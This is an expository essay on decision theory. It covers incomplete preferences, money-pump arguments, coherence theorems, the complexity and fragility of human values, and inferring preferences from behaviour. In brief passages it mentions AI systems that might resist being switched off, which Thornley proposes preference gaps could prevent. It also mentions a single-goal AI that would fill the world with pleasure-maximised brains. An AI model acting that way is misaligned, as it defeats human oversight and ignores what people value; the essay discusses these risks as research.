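Defenders of Never Worse have a reason to reject Neutrality, because they think it matters which prizes go together. Doody therefore looked for a contradiction that relies on neither principle.

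Doody proposes replacing Neutrality with *Orthogonal Equipoise*. This principle applies when you can compare what two options would give you on each possible result. You should be indifferent between them if the possible advantages of one, weighted by their probabilities, balance those of the other. You never have to compare a prize on heads with a prize on tails.

A button marked "Skiing" gives you the skiing trip on heads if you push it and on tails if you don't. Either way, you are comparing a skiing trip with nothing, so there is no gap, and you should be indifferent about pushing it. A second button gives you the beach holiday on tails if you push it and on heads if you don't. If you push neither button, you get the beach on heads and skiing on tails, as with the regular box. If you push both, you get skiing on heads and the beach on tails, as with the larger box without the $20. As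 long as having one holiday doesn't affect the value of the other, pushing each button makes no difference, so you should be indifferent between the two boxes without the $20. Neutrality gave the same result, and it again implies that you should take the $20.

Doody proposes replacing Never Worse with *Never Worse, Likely Better*. It says that if there is no result on which you prefer Y's prize to X's, and you will probably prefer X's prize, you are not required to prefer Y. This is much harder to reject than Never Worse, because the likelihood that you will prefer X's prize is a definite reason to choose X.

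Now suppose you can pay $2.50 to be sure of getting the larger box with its $20, or you can roll a six-sided die. If you roll a 1, you get the regular box, and on any other number you get the larger box with its $20 for free.

| Option | Heads, 1 | Heads, 2–6 | Tails, 1 | Tails, 2–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Skiing + $17.50 | Skiing + $17.50 | Beach + $17.50 | Beach + $17.50 |
| Roll | Beach | Skiing + $20 | Skiing | Beach + $20 |

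Five times in six you will prefer what you get by rolling, and on a 1 you will have no preference, so you are not required to pay.

Doody then uses Orthogonal Equipoise, dominance and transitivity to show that you *are* required to pay. The argument assumes that you value money in proportion to its amount, and it uses two intermediate options. Paying is better than the regular box with a certain $17, by the same reasoning as in the button example. The regular box with $17 is better than the regular box with a five-sixths chance of $20.25, because that chance is worth only about $16.88. This last option is better than rolling the die, which gives the same chances of each holiday but $20 instead of $20.25. So paying is better than rolling.

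Doody thinks the most promising replies are to reject transitivity or to reject Never Worse, Likely Better. People who look only at the chances of each prize will reject Never Worse, Likely Better. Doody thinks people who favour principles like Never Worse should instead reject transitivity, at the risk of becoming money pumps.

It seems more reasonable to reject Never Worse, Likely Better. The principle treats a roll of 1 as a draw because you have no preference between the two holidays. But if you roll a 1, you also go without $17.50, and getting a different holiday doesn't cancel that loss. Francis and Gustafsson make a similar point about careers. If a toss swaps law and poetry but adds a dollar to both salaries, the possible gains and losses in fulfilment balance out, and the extra dollar remains a reason to take the toss.

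### Adding up incomplete preferences

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that each person's ranking and the overall ranking are complete. Danan and colleagues drop both assumptions. In their version, each person has a set of utility functions, and so does society. The Pareto premise is that if everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does society.

They prove that, given a technical condition, every function in society's set has the form

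a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

plus a constant, where u₁ comes from the first person's set, u₂ from the second person's, and so on. None of the weights is negative. When each set contains just one function, this is Harsanyi's original result.

The choice of Pareto premise matters more when people's preferences have gaps than it did for Harsanyi. One premise is that society is indifferent whenever every individual is. It rarely applies here, because people with preference gaps are rarely exactly indifferent. Danan and colleagues show that if we assume only this premise, society can count one person twice, adding one of that person's utility functions and subtracting another.

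Society's ranking can also be more complete than the rankings of its members. If Bob cannot rank a career in law against one in philosophy, society can use one of his utility functions to conclude that law would be better for him. The Pareto premise allows this because it applies only when Bob himself can rank the careers, but it does not settle whether anybody should make that judgement for him.

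The reverse case is more important for utilitarianism. Suppose Ann and Bob both have complete rankings but society's ranking has gaps. Each of society's functions is then a weighted sum of their utilities, but the weights may vary. Let Ann's weight range from 0.3 to 0.7, with the rest going to Bob, and write their utilities as a pair. Then (10, 0) is worth between 3 and 7, so it is better than (2, 2), worse than (8, 8) and incommensurable with (4, 4). If we allow every pair of positive weights, society prefers one lottery to another only when it is at least as good for both Ann and Bob and better for one of them, which is the Pareto principle again. Someone can therefore accept the rest of Harsanyi's argument and avoid any trade-off between people, as long as they deny that the overall ranking has to be complete.

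A utilitarian can reply that, by impartiality, (10, 0) is exactly as good as (0, 10) if Ann's and Bob's utilities measure their welfare on the same scale. Every function in society's set must then give Ann and Bob equal weights, which leaves a single, complete ranking. But a critic can use the small-improvement argument to question whether the two outcomes are equally good. If they are, raising Ann's 10 to 10.1 must make the first outcome better than the second. Someone who doubts that we can compare people's welfare so finely may think that the extra 0.1 doesn't make it better, in which case the original outcomes were not equally good.

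## Whether gaps in preference are irrational

Someone torn between law and philosophy eventually has to choose a career, but their choice doesn't show that their preferences are complete. They may prefer the career they pick or be indifferent between the two, but people can also pick arbitrarily when they have a preference gap, as Thornley (2023) explains in *There are no coherence theorems*. So anyone who thinks rational preferences must be complete needs an argument. The usual one is that a gap can cost you money.

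### Losing $20 in two permitted steps

Suppose again that you have no preference between a skiing trip and a beach holiday, and that adding $20 to either would not change this. You hold a voucher for skiing plus $20.

1. A travel agent offers you the beach holiday in exchange. You have no preference, so you may accept, and you do.
2. The agent then offers you skiing without the $20 in exchange for the beach. Again you have no preference, and again you accept.

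You now have your original skiing trip and $20 less. Someone exactly indifferent between the beach and skiing with $20 would avoid this loss, because they would prefer the beach to skiing without the $20 and so would refuse the second swap.

Ruth Chang suggested this money pump in 1997. It is weaker than the pump against circular preferences, in which the victim prefers every trade, because here you could refuse either swap without acting against any preference. If you refuse the second, you go to the beach and the travel agent has gained nothing.

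Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, describe a version that could go on for ever. You swap the beach for skiing, pay ten cents to upgrade to a slightly better skiing trip, swap that for the beach, and start again ten cents poorer. They leave the problem aside, but suggest that people who make plans or look back at their past choices may be able to avoid it.

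Bales and colleagues think gaps can be rational, partly because there are infinitely many possible outcomes and nobody's mind could hold consistent preferences over all of them. Gustafsson replies in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that a calculator can work out any sum we ask for without storing all the answers. In his view, a preference is likewise a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them, so completeness does not require an infinite memory. His reply seems right, but it shows only that complete preferences are possible.

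### A pump that forces the loss

Gustafsson tries to show that the loss is forced, not just permitted. He assumes that you know in advance every offer you will get, since otherwise you might lose only because the travel agent knew more than you did.

He first argues that you must refuse the first swap in Chang's pump. Giving up skiing with $20 and ending with skiing alone is an irrational sequence of choices, so at least one of the choices must be irrational. By the second swap, the original voucher has gone and you are choosing between two holidays you cannot rank, so the second choice can't be irrational and the first must be. Whether a choice is irrational cannot depend on what you will do later, so the first swap is irrational even if you would have kept the beach holiday.

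This caution protects you from Chang's pump, but Gustafsson builds another that exploits it. You start with skiing plus $20, and the travel agent makes you up to four offers. The offers stop once you accept one, and you keep skiing plus $20 if you refuse them all.

| Offer | What you get if you accept | What a cautious person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skiing + $10 | Accepts |
| 2 | Skiing | Accepts or refuses |
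| 3 | Beach + $10 | Accepts |
| 4 | Beach | Accepts or refuses |

You can see why by working backwards. At offer 4, you would be choosing between the beach and skiing with $20, so you could choose either. At offer 3, refusing might therefore leave you with the beach without the $10, and it could not get you anything you prefer to the beach with $10, so you would accept. At offer 2, you would in effect be choosing between skiing and the beach with $10, so you could again choose either. At offer 1, refusing might leave you with skiing alone, which is worse than skiing with $10. It also could not get you anything you prefer to skiing with $10, because you would never get past offer 3 to keep the full $20. So you must accept offer 1, and you lose $10 that you could have kept by refusing every offer.

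The argument relies on all of these premises:

| Gustafsson's premise | Roughly what it means |
|---|---|
| Backward induction | As long as you have made no mistake, you predict your later rational choices and plan around them |
| Unexploitability | It is irrational to pay for something when you know you could keep it for free |
| Weak Insensitivity to Souring | A gap survives making at least one of the options slightly worse |
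| Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity | If a gap survives making one option slightly worse, it survives doing the same to the other |
| Decision-Tree Separability | What it is rational to choose depends only on what can still happen |
| Irrationality of Single Sourings | It is irrational to pass up an option and then choose a slightly worse version of it |
| Rational Decomposition | If your beliefs and preferences are rational but a sequence of choices is not, one of the choices is irrational |
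| Future-Choice Independence | Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what you actually do later |
| Preferential Invulnerability | Preferences are irrational if they would force such a loss in some possible situation |
| Possibility of the pump | Somebody with gaps could face these four offers |

Gustafsson treats Weak Insensitivity to Souring as a stipulation about what counts as a gap. Most of the controversy concerns Decision-Tree Separability.

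### Refusing anything worse than what you turned down

Thornley proposes that people with gaps in their preferences never choose an option they like less than one they have already turned down. In Chang's pump, someone who follows this policy and gives up skiing with $20 for the beach will then refuse skiing alone.

The policy also removes the need for caution in Gustafsson's pump. You will not accept skiing alone at offer 2 if you have refused skiing with $10, or the beach alone at offer 4 if you have refused the beach with $10. Refusing offer 1 can therefore lead only to the beach with $10 or to skiing with $20, and neither is worse than skiing with $10. Thornley later added a forward-looking version, the *Caprice Rule*, under which you avoid any sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to something you prefer. This excludes accepting offer 1, because you could refuse everything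 and keep the $20.

Thornley proves that the policy can never make you act against your preferences, provided that you foresee the offers and your strict preferences are transitive. Suppose you turned down X and now have to choose between Y and Z. The policy rules out Y because you prefer X to Y, but you prefer Y to Z. By transitivity, you also prefer X to Z. So when you were offered X, you could already see that both Y and Z were worse, and you would have taken X.

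Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves more general results for a similar rule, some of which cover choices with chance events. Unforeseen offers can still cause regret. For example, you might trade skiing plus $20 for the beach, then learn that you could have had skiing plus $50. But Petersen points out that people with complete preferences can have the same bad luck.

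### Letting the past break ties

Gustafsson discusses a rule of this kind, the *Conservative Approach*, under which you follow your plan unless you prefer to abandon it. He grants that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required this, but he doesn't think it does. Suppose you have reached offer 4 and are choosing between the beach and skiing with $20. You planned not to take the beach alone because you could have had the beach with $10. That offer has gone, so, like a sunk cost, it gives you no reason to refuse the beach now.

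The rule does make choice depend on the past. Two travellers with the same preferences may both have to choose between the beach and skiing alone, and only the one who earlier gave up skiing with $20 has to choose the beach. But this differs from honouring sunk costs, which leads people to do things they would rather not do, such as sitting through a dreadful film because they paid for the ticket. The rule applies only when your preferences leave the choice open, so it never requires you to act against them. If you may settle such a choice by tossing a coin, you may also settle it on the basis of what you turned down earlier.

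Gustafsson's objection therefore shows at most that rationality doesn't *require* you to follow the rule. This matters to his argument because his cautious person guards against any choice they could rationally make later, even one they are certain they won't make. This caution seems excessive, because if you know you will refuse the beach alone at offer 4, turning down the beach with $10 at offer 3 carries no risk.

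Someone who defends gaps on these grounds still has to explain what is wrong with a person who ignores the rule and loses $20. The defender can deny Rational Decomposition and say that the sequence of swaps was foolish although neither swap was. This is not so strange, since a student can reasonably take any particular evening off from writing a thesis but not every evening.

### Are there coherence theorems?

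Thornley's essay is mainly about a stronger claim, which is common in writing on AI safety. According to this claim, "coherence theorems" prove that any agent who cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley went through the theorems that people cite and found that none of them proves this:

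| Theorem | Why it does not establish the claim |
|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | They show which preferences fit expected utility theory, and do not mention losses |
| Dutch book arguments, Cox's theorem | They constrain degrees of belief, not preferences |
| Complete class theorem | It does concern such losses, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences |

Gustafsson's arguments come closest to showing that gaps in preference are irrational, but they rely on the disputable premises above. His money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness, so if his argument for completeness fails, the others don't apply to people with gaps in their preferences.

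A commenter replied with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for moving from any situation to any other, and never loses money overall on a cycle of moves. If it would pay $2 to move from A to B and $3 to move from B to C, it must demand at least $5 to move from C back to A. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem, but it rules out only cycles, and the commenter acknowledged that it assumes completeness by giving the agent a price for every move. By the end they agreed about the mathematics, but not about whether earlier writers had made a mistake or had just left out a premise, as people often do when they put a theorem into words. The omission is serious for anyone asking whether gaps are rational, because they are asking whether a rational agent's preferences must be complete.

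### Acting as if there were no gaps

Once you have traded skiing plus $20 for the beach, the rule makes you refuse to swap the beach for skiing without the $20, as if you preferred the beach. Over many offers, the rule might fill in so many gaps that you end up acting on a complete ranking. Petersen calls this worry *trammelling*.

Petersen thinks that when you can foresee the offers, the worry rests on confusing picking with preferring. A mule that can't compare hay with water might stand five metres from each. If it sets off towards the hay, we can predict that it will get there, but it has not acquired a preference for hay.

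Unforeseen offers can cause some trammelling, but Petersen proves a limit to it. Suppose all the options fall into classes, so that you can rank any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. If your preferences are transitive and no chance events are involved, the choice between the best options in each class stays open, however many offers you have refused.

The proof does not cover most hard choices, because their options don't fall into such classes. You can rank skiing with a million dollars against both the beach and skiing alone. If these options did fall into such classes, all three would be in the same one, and you could rank the beach against skiing alone, which you can't. So Petersen's limit protects gaps that no bonus could close, but not the more familiar gaps that a large enough bonus would close.

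In the comments below the essay, the researcher John Wentworth objected that under the rule the agent still completes its preferences, only at the start. He argued that the agent somehow picks a plan and then behaves as if it had complete preferences favouring that plan. Petersen replied that the agent's original attitude to the plans has not changed, and that a slight improvement to one would not have excluded the others.

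We could observe this difference if we could repeat the choice. Suppose you faced it a hundred times and went skiing about half the time. If we then added a dollar to the skiing trip, an indifferent person would ski every time, but you would still often go to the beach. People usually choose a career only once, however. For any single outcome that the rule permits, we can construct a complete ranking that puts it at the top. The ranking fits what the person did, but it may be wrong about what they would have done if the other career had paid slightly more.

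### Two people with vetoes

Wentworth once argued that a committee whose members can veto any change has incomplete preferences and cannot be exploited. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, retract this and argue that such a committee would gain by completing its preferences. They imagine sharing a pizza. John Wentworth's utilities are 2 for mushroom, 3 for pepperoni and 1 for anchovy, and David Lorell's are 1, 2 and 3. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. John would veto a switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto a switch from anchovy to pepperoni.

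Suppose that over a hundred evenings they have a mushroom pizza and an offer of anchovy on 30, and an anchovy pizza and an offer of pepperoni on 70. The table gives the average results of three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's total | David's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 30 | 70 | 0 | 130 | 240 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0 | 30 | 70 | 240 | 230 |
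| John gives up his veto, and David gives up his with probability 3/7 | 0 | 70 | 30 | 160 | 270 |

If both simply give up their vetoes, David loses. The random contract keeps the number of anchovy pizzas the same and turns 30 mushroom pizzas into pepperoni, so both gain. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract like this is available whenever a group prefers B to A and cannot rank some third option C against either. They conclude that only complete preferences, or preferences equivalent to complete ones, are stable. The same reasoning could apply to one person with a set of utility functions, because every function in the set ranks the new pattern of results above the old one.

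Thornley replied in the comments that the loss comes from the veto, not from the gap. A person who foresees an offer of pepperoni can accept anchovy to get it, and the Caprice Rule tells them to do so if they would otherwise end up with mushroom. Wentworth answered that people rarely know which offers are coming. Thornley responded by treating an uncertain offer as a lottery. If there is a 50% chance of a pepperoni offer, accepting anchovy is a lottery between the two toppings, which the person can compare with mushroom. If they don't foresee the possibility, they miss out on the pepperoni, but they have no reason to change their preferences because they don't know what they missed.

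Wentworth and Lorell's argument is stronger when evolution or a programmer shapes the preferences of an agent that does not look ahead, because fewer gaps might then bring better results. But a programmer might also want the gaps. Thornley hopes to use them to build AI systems with no reason to stop people from switching them off.

The argument also works only if both kinds of trade have some chance of happening. If nobody ever offers pepperoni for anchovy, John has no reason to give up his veto. Commenters pointed out that many important choices are irreversible, so a good trade later cannot make up for a bad one. Contracts may also cost too much to arrange, and bargaining can break down when people have private information. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that John and David may also disagree about how likely each offer is and so find no probabilities that suit them both.

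These problems limit how often people would complete their preferences by contract. Even without them, the contract would not show the correct weights for John's and David's tastes. If we count David's utility twice, anchovy and pepperoni both score 7 and mushroom scores 4, which fits the random contract. If we count the two equally, pepperoni beats anchovy by 5 to 4, and both vetoes should be removed. One arrangement is better for John and the other is better for David, so their original joint preferences do not determine which weights to use.

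### A case against gaps without a money pump

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, argue against gaps in how good outcomes are, without using a sequence of trades. Suppose that life as an artist and life as a banker are incomparable, and that an extra $1,000 a year for the artist would not change this. A fair coin decides the careers of two people:

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
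|---|---|---|
| Different careers | Ann is an artist, Bob is a banker | Ann is a banker, Bob is an artist |
| Same career | Both are artists with an extra $1,000 | Both are bankers |

If the careers are incomparable, it seems that no result of one lottery is better than any result of the other. By Negative Dominance, neither lottery is better. But the lottery in which Ann and Bob have the same career gives each of them the same chance of each career as the other lottery does, and adds $1,000 to the artist's life. It is therefore better for each of them, so by a weak form of ex ante Pareto it is better overall. If both principles are true, the careers cannot be incomparable.

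Tarsney and colleagues think that people who believe in incomparable lives should give up Negative Dominance. As with Mira's marbles and matchsticks, this is easiest for those who explain gaps by vagueness. Francis and Gustafsson's 2025 argument about jobs and holidays strengthens this reply, because it gives independent reasons to reject Negative Dominance. But principles such as Never Worse imply Negative Dominance, so anyone who rejects it must also reject them. This makes the reply harder to accept for those who are sympathetic to such principles, including Doody, and Bales and colleagues.

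### What is at stake for plural values

If rationality does require completeness, people can still have plural values, but they need a definite answer to every choice between them. Someone torn between law and philosophy would have to settle on an exact salary at which the two careers were equally attractive. Money-pump arguments don't determine that salary, because a person who settles on £40,000 is as safe from exploitation as one who settles on £90,000.

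If gaps in preference are permissible, people can leave some of their values unranked and still avoid losses by remembering what they have turned down. Their choices may come to fit a single utility function, as Wentworth expects. But the function's exchange rates between friendship and knowledge might then reflect an arbitrary early choice, so we could not use them to tell how much each value matters.

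The same issue arises for anyone who uses gaps to escape Harsanyi's trade-offs between people. Suppose again that Ann's weight in the overall ranking can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, with the rest going to Bob. The welfare levels (10, 0) and (9, 0) are each incommensurable with (4, 4). A government could move from (10, 0) to (4, 4), and its successor could move from (4, 4) to (9, 0), without either choosing something it ranked lower. Overall, Ann would lose a unit of welfare and Bob would gain nothing. To prevent this, the second government would have to treat the first one's choices as its own.

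## Values too complex to write down

Suppose someone has filled every gap in their preferences and satisfies all four VNM axioms. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, they have a utility function. But it doesn't follow that anybody, including them, could write it down. It is easy to run four questions together here:

- Does a utility function for this person's values exist?
- Does it have a short description?
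- Can anyone state it?
- Can an observer work it out from what the person does?

The theorem bears only on whether the utility function exists. It holds equally for a stamp collector whose function fits on one line and for somebody whose function would fill a library. People can also predict someone's preferences without being able to state the rule behind them, even when that rule is short. Someone who spends a day in galleries with a friend may learn to predict which paintings she will like long before they can say why, and the rule they eventually find may be short.

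### A million numbers or twenty

If we describe lives by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the person is healthy and whether they have children, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible lives. A utility function can give each life a number unrelated to the others. Reading all these numbers aloud at one a minute, day and night, would take almost two years. If the function is additive, about 20 weights are enough to specify it.

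| What the function allows | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| Each feature adds a fixed amount | 20 |
| Any two features may also interact | 210 |
| Any three may also interact | 1,350 |
| Anything at all | 1,048,576 |

A function can need many numbers in such a list and still have a short description. Suppose a life is worth 1 if it has an even number of the 20 features and 0 otherwise. All the features interact, yet one sentence describes the function. An object's *Kolmogorov complexity* is the length of its shortest description, meaning the shortest computer program that outputs it. This length depends on the programming language, since a language could have a one-letter name for any particular function. The lengths in any two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, whatever the object, though that amount may be large.

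Most objects have no short program, because there are far more objects than short programs. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 zeros and ones, but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 digits. So fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program more than ten digits shorter than the string. Likewise, if we mark each of the million lives "good" or "bad", almost no possible set of marks has a description much shorter than the full list.

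### Yudkowsky's case for complexity

In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky uses a count like this to argue that attempts to reduce human values to one simple principle will fail. He asks whether programmers could give an AI system a short goal and have it act acceptably without learning anything more about people. His first reason for doubt is a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that many cultures value for their own sake. It includes health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation, and few of the items look like versions of one another.

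The count is weak evidence on its own, because our values were not set at random, and lists produced by a causal process can often be compressed. A table of tide times looks irregular, but a fairly short formula involving the sun and moon generates most of it. Yudkowsky needs a reason to think that values are less compressible than tide tables, and he finds one in evolution.

Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most copies of an animal's genes. *Thou Art Godshatter* points out that an animal could in principle have spreading its genes as its only goal. It would need no separate desire for food, because it would know that starving animals don't reproduce. But people first understood natural selection less than two centuries ago, and earlier brains could not work out that eating an apple in autumn would help them have offspring the next summer. Instead of the single goal, animals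 evolved what Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire", including desires for sugar, sex and allies. When our ancestors became able to make elaborate plans, they planned how to get the things they already enjoyed. So people use contraception and listen to Bach, whether or not either spreads their genes.

In *Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky uses this point against people who propose a single goal for a powerful AI system. One such proposal was to maximise complexity. Its supporters said the system would encourage mothers to love their children, because that relationship is complex. Yudkowsky replies that the system would look for something more complex than that relationship, and that anyone who recommends complexity because it leads to parental love evidently values the love itself.

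A short description of human values could also be useless in practice. Yudkowsky imagines a tiny program that runs evolution repeatedly until it produces a species like ours, then reads off that species' values. Running it would take an unrealistic amount of computing power, and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species.

### Pills for the joy of discovery

The most popular single principle is happiness. In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky recalls a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock, who predicted that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery, and do it better than science. Yudkowsky said he would make sure never to take them. He accepts that happiness plays a part in most of what people do, but reducing every value to happiness requires showing that happiness is the *only* consequence that matters. If he takes an ibuprofen while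 writing, it reduces his pain, but he may have taken it mainly to finish the essay.

Yudkowsky doesn't think discovery or art has value without anyone to enjoy it. A screensaver that makes beautiful pictures in a locked room is worth nothing to him. He thinks a discovery has its full value only if it is real and somebody takes joy in it. This makes truth and joy complements, like Dan's health and work, so we cannot describe even this small part of his values as a weighted sum of the two.

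A hedonist can accept all this as a description of what Yudkowsky wants. Like Nozick's experience machine, the pill shows that many people want more than pleasant feelings, but they may be wrong to want it. The hedonist does have to accept some strange results, though. An agent with limited power that wanted only happiness might promote freedom, because more freedom usually makes people a little happier. With enough power, Yudkowsky argues, the same agent would fill the world with brains set to maximum pleasure.

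### What happens if one value is missing

Yudkowsky also claims that value is *fragile*. If an AI system had 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte description of a worthwhile life, it might achieve none of the possible value instead of 95%. For example, the missing part might be the requirement that somebody be conscious to experience the life.

The claim that values are fragile is separate from the claim that they are complex, because fragility depends on how the features combine. If 20 features of equal weight add up, an agent that ignores one of them loses at most a twentieth of the total. If consciousness multiplies the value of everything else, an agent that ignores it may lose everything. Fragility also depends on how widely the agent searches. An agent choosing among ordinary human lives will never meet one that has friendship and achievement but no consciousness. An agent that designs lives from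 scratch might, especially if consciousness takes a lot of resources to produce. So complex values need not be fragile, and even a very short function can be fragile if it is a product of two things and someone omits one of them.

### Complex motives and considered values

The evolutionary story explains people's motives, but people do not endorse all of them. Nobody thinks that the involuntary swearing of some people with Tourette's syndrome expresses what they value. A gambler may wish the casino had no appeal. Many people would happily be without boredom, even though it seems to give us a reason to want a varied future.

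A person's many separate values might reduce to a few if we count only the values they would hold in *reflective equilibrium*, after adjusting their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit. A commenter on *Fake Utility Functions* recommends trying to compress one's morality into as few principles as possible and looking at where the short version goes wrong. The commenter often finds that the original morality needs to change instead. Someone who reflects like this could become a utilitarian with a short formula.

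Defenders of complexity have two good answers. First, some values give the people who hold them a reason to keep them. A mother who thinks hard about her love for her daughter is unlikely to conclude that she should get rid of it. Second, simple theories become more complex when we try to make them exact. A utilitarian who wants to program a computer has to define pleasure so that a machine doesn't count as ten times happier because it stores a larger number. They must also specify whether two identical copies of a mind count twice and how to compare infinite populations.

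Yudkowsky says that nobody can show conclusively that value is complex without settling what makes something valuable, for instance through reflective equilibrium. That seems right, and the complexity of people's values may vary from person to person. People who trust their attachments will probably keep most of them on reflection, while people who start with a strong preference for simple principles may discard many. Evolution gave both groups a similar jumble of motives, so we can't infer from our evolutionary history how long a description their considered values would need.

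### Do people have a utility function at all?

Sceptics think most people have no utility function to describe. A person could have one by choosing so consistently that some function fits their choices, or by having a formula and trying to maximise it, but most people do neither. They may be certain for years that freedom from authority is one of their basic values, then let somebody argue them out of it.

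*Against utility functions* recommends dropping the term from discussions of human ethics, because some people become convinced that they know their own utility function and draw bizarre conclusions from it. Its author adds in the comments that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has hidden assumptions, such as that agents know every probability exactly and can calculate utilities in time to act. Another commenter objects that these are assumptions about an agent that calculates with a utility function, whereas the theorem requires only preferences that satisfy the axioms. The objection is correct, but it is hard to see how anyone could keep preferences over a million possible lives consistent unless a fairly simple rule generated them. The more complex someone's values are, the less likely their actual choices are to fit any utility function.

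According to *Morality is not about willpower*, we can always fit a function to what a person has done by adding enough parameters. But we learn very little about the person from a method that fits any behaviour, as with the hospital that wrote probabilities into its outcomes. *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* grants that an "insanely complex" function could model someone, but asks whether that would be useful.

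Some behaviour looks inconsistent but isn't. A man who wants a relationship when he is single and wants to be single when he is in one may seem to have circular preferences. But drivers want petrol when the tank is empty and not when it is full, and their preferences are consistent. A real inconsistency requires people to rank the same options in opposite ways when nothing relevant has changed.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

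Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, produced such a case. They asked 173 male students to choose between two bets in each of several pairs. The bets in a pair had roughly the same expected value, but one was much safer:

| | Safer bet | Riskier bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 99% chance of $4 | 33% chance of $16 |
| Chance of losing | 1% chance of losing $1 | 67% chance of losing $2 |
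| Expected value | $3.95 | $3.94 |

After about an hour of other work, the students imagined that they owned a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. In the six pairs that Lichtenstein and Slovic analysed, 127 students (73%) reversed their preference every time they had chosen the safer bet, putting a higher price on the riskier one. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it.

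No utility function fits these answers. Suppose a student chooses the safer bet but would sell it for $4 and the riskier one for $6. Then

riskier bet ~ $6 ≻ $4 ~ safer bet ≻ riskier bet

and by transitivity the student prefers the riskier bet to itself. Indifference doesn't explain the pattern, because students who reversed reported preferences just as strong as those of students who didn't. Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. When they choose between bets, they have no such starting point.

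The students in this experiment only imagined the bets, so Lichtenstein and Slovic tested another 14 students with real money and a roulette wheel. These students answered each question three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the third. They chose the safer bet 57% of the time, and in more than half of those cases they still priced the riskier bet higher.

In *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals*, López-Pérez and Spiegelman (2024) tested whether people reverse their preferences because they forget one bet while pricing the other. They had 96 participants keep a written record of the bets and their answers, and let them say they were indifferent. The usual reversal still occurred 19% of the time, more often than among participants who kept no record.

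People's original preferences do not settle which of the two conflicting answers to correct. A defender of utility functions can say that one answer is a mistake, which people would correct if somebody showed them the conflict. Perhaps they would, but they would have to choose which one, so the resulting utility function would be partly their own invention.

### Inferring what people want from what they do

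If people make mistakes, an observer has to separate what they want from how badly they pursue it. Computer scientists who work on *inverse reinforcement learning* face this problem because they try to infer people's goals from their behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that the problem cannot be solved from behaviour alone.

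A person can be modelled as a *reward function* R, which scores each possible act in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns R into behaviour, with all the person's biases included. An observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation looks for a pair (p, R) that produces this behaviour.

Finding such a pair is too easy. Suppose Eva always orders fish instead of steak:

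| What Eva wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Fish | She picks what she wants |
| Steak | She picks the opposite of what she wants |
| Nothing in particular | She orders fish out of sheer habit |

All three explanations fit everything Eva does. Any reward function fits if we combine it with a planner that ignores rewards and outputs her actual behaviour.

Scientists usually deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation, a rule known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity and find that the razor doesn't help. Applying p to R gives Eva's behaviour, so no pair (p, R) can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. But two silly pairs are hardly any longer than that description, which puts them among the simplest explanations available. In one, Eva wants nothing and simply behaves as she does, and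 in the other, her only desire is to do exactly what she does.

For every pair (p, R), another pair reverses both the planner and the reward, so that the person wants the opposite but always acts against that desire. The two pairs produce the same behaviour, and their descriptions differ in length by little more than two minus signs. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite.

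These results assume a reasonable programming language. Mindermann and Armstrong also argue, without a proof, that a sensible explanation of human behaviour would be longer than the silly ones, because it has to specify people's biases. In one experiment they mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what people want would have to include the size of each such error.

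Asking Eva does not solve the problem, because her answers are behaviour too. Studying her brain might give us more evidence, since the theorem is only about behaviour. But we would still have to decide which processes in her brain count as wanting something and which as making a mistake.

In everyday life, people are good at inferring what others want from what they do. Two strangers who see a man lock himself out of his car agree that he didn't mean to. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions cannot come from observation alone. An observer who adopts them can infer a lot, but critics of an inference can dispute the assumptions as well as the data.

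Even a correct assumption about how people plan may not be enough to infer what they value from what they do. Many people would take £100 today over £110 tomorrow, but £110 in 31 days over £100 in 30. Psychologists call this *hyperbolic discounting*. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that when the effect of a delay depends on how soon it comes, an agent's behaviour generally reveals too little about its rewards to identify the policy that would be best for it.

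### Utility functions for language models

Researchers can ask a language model to compare thousands of pairs of outcomes, a task that would tire a person out. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders, because the order can affect the answer.

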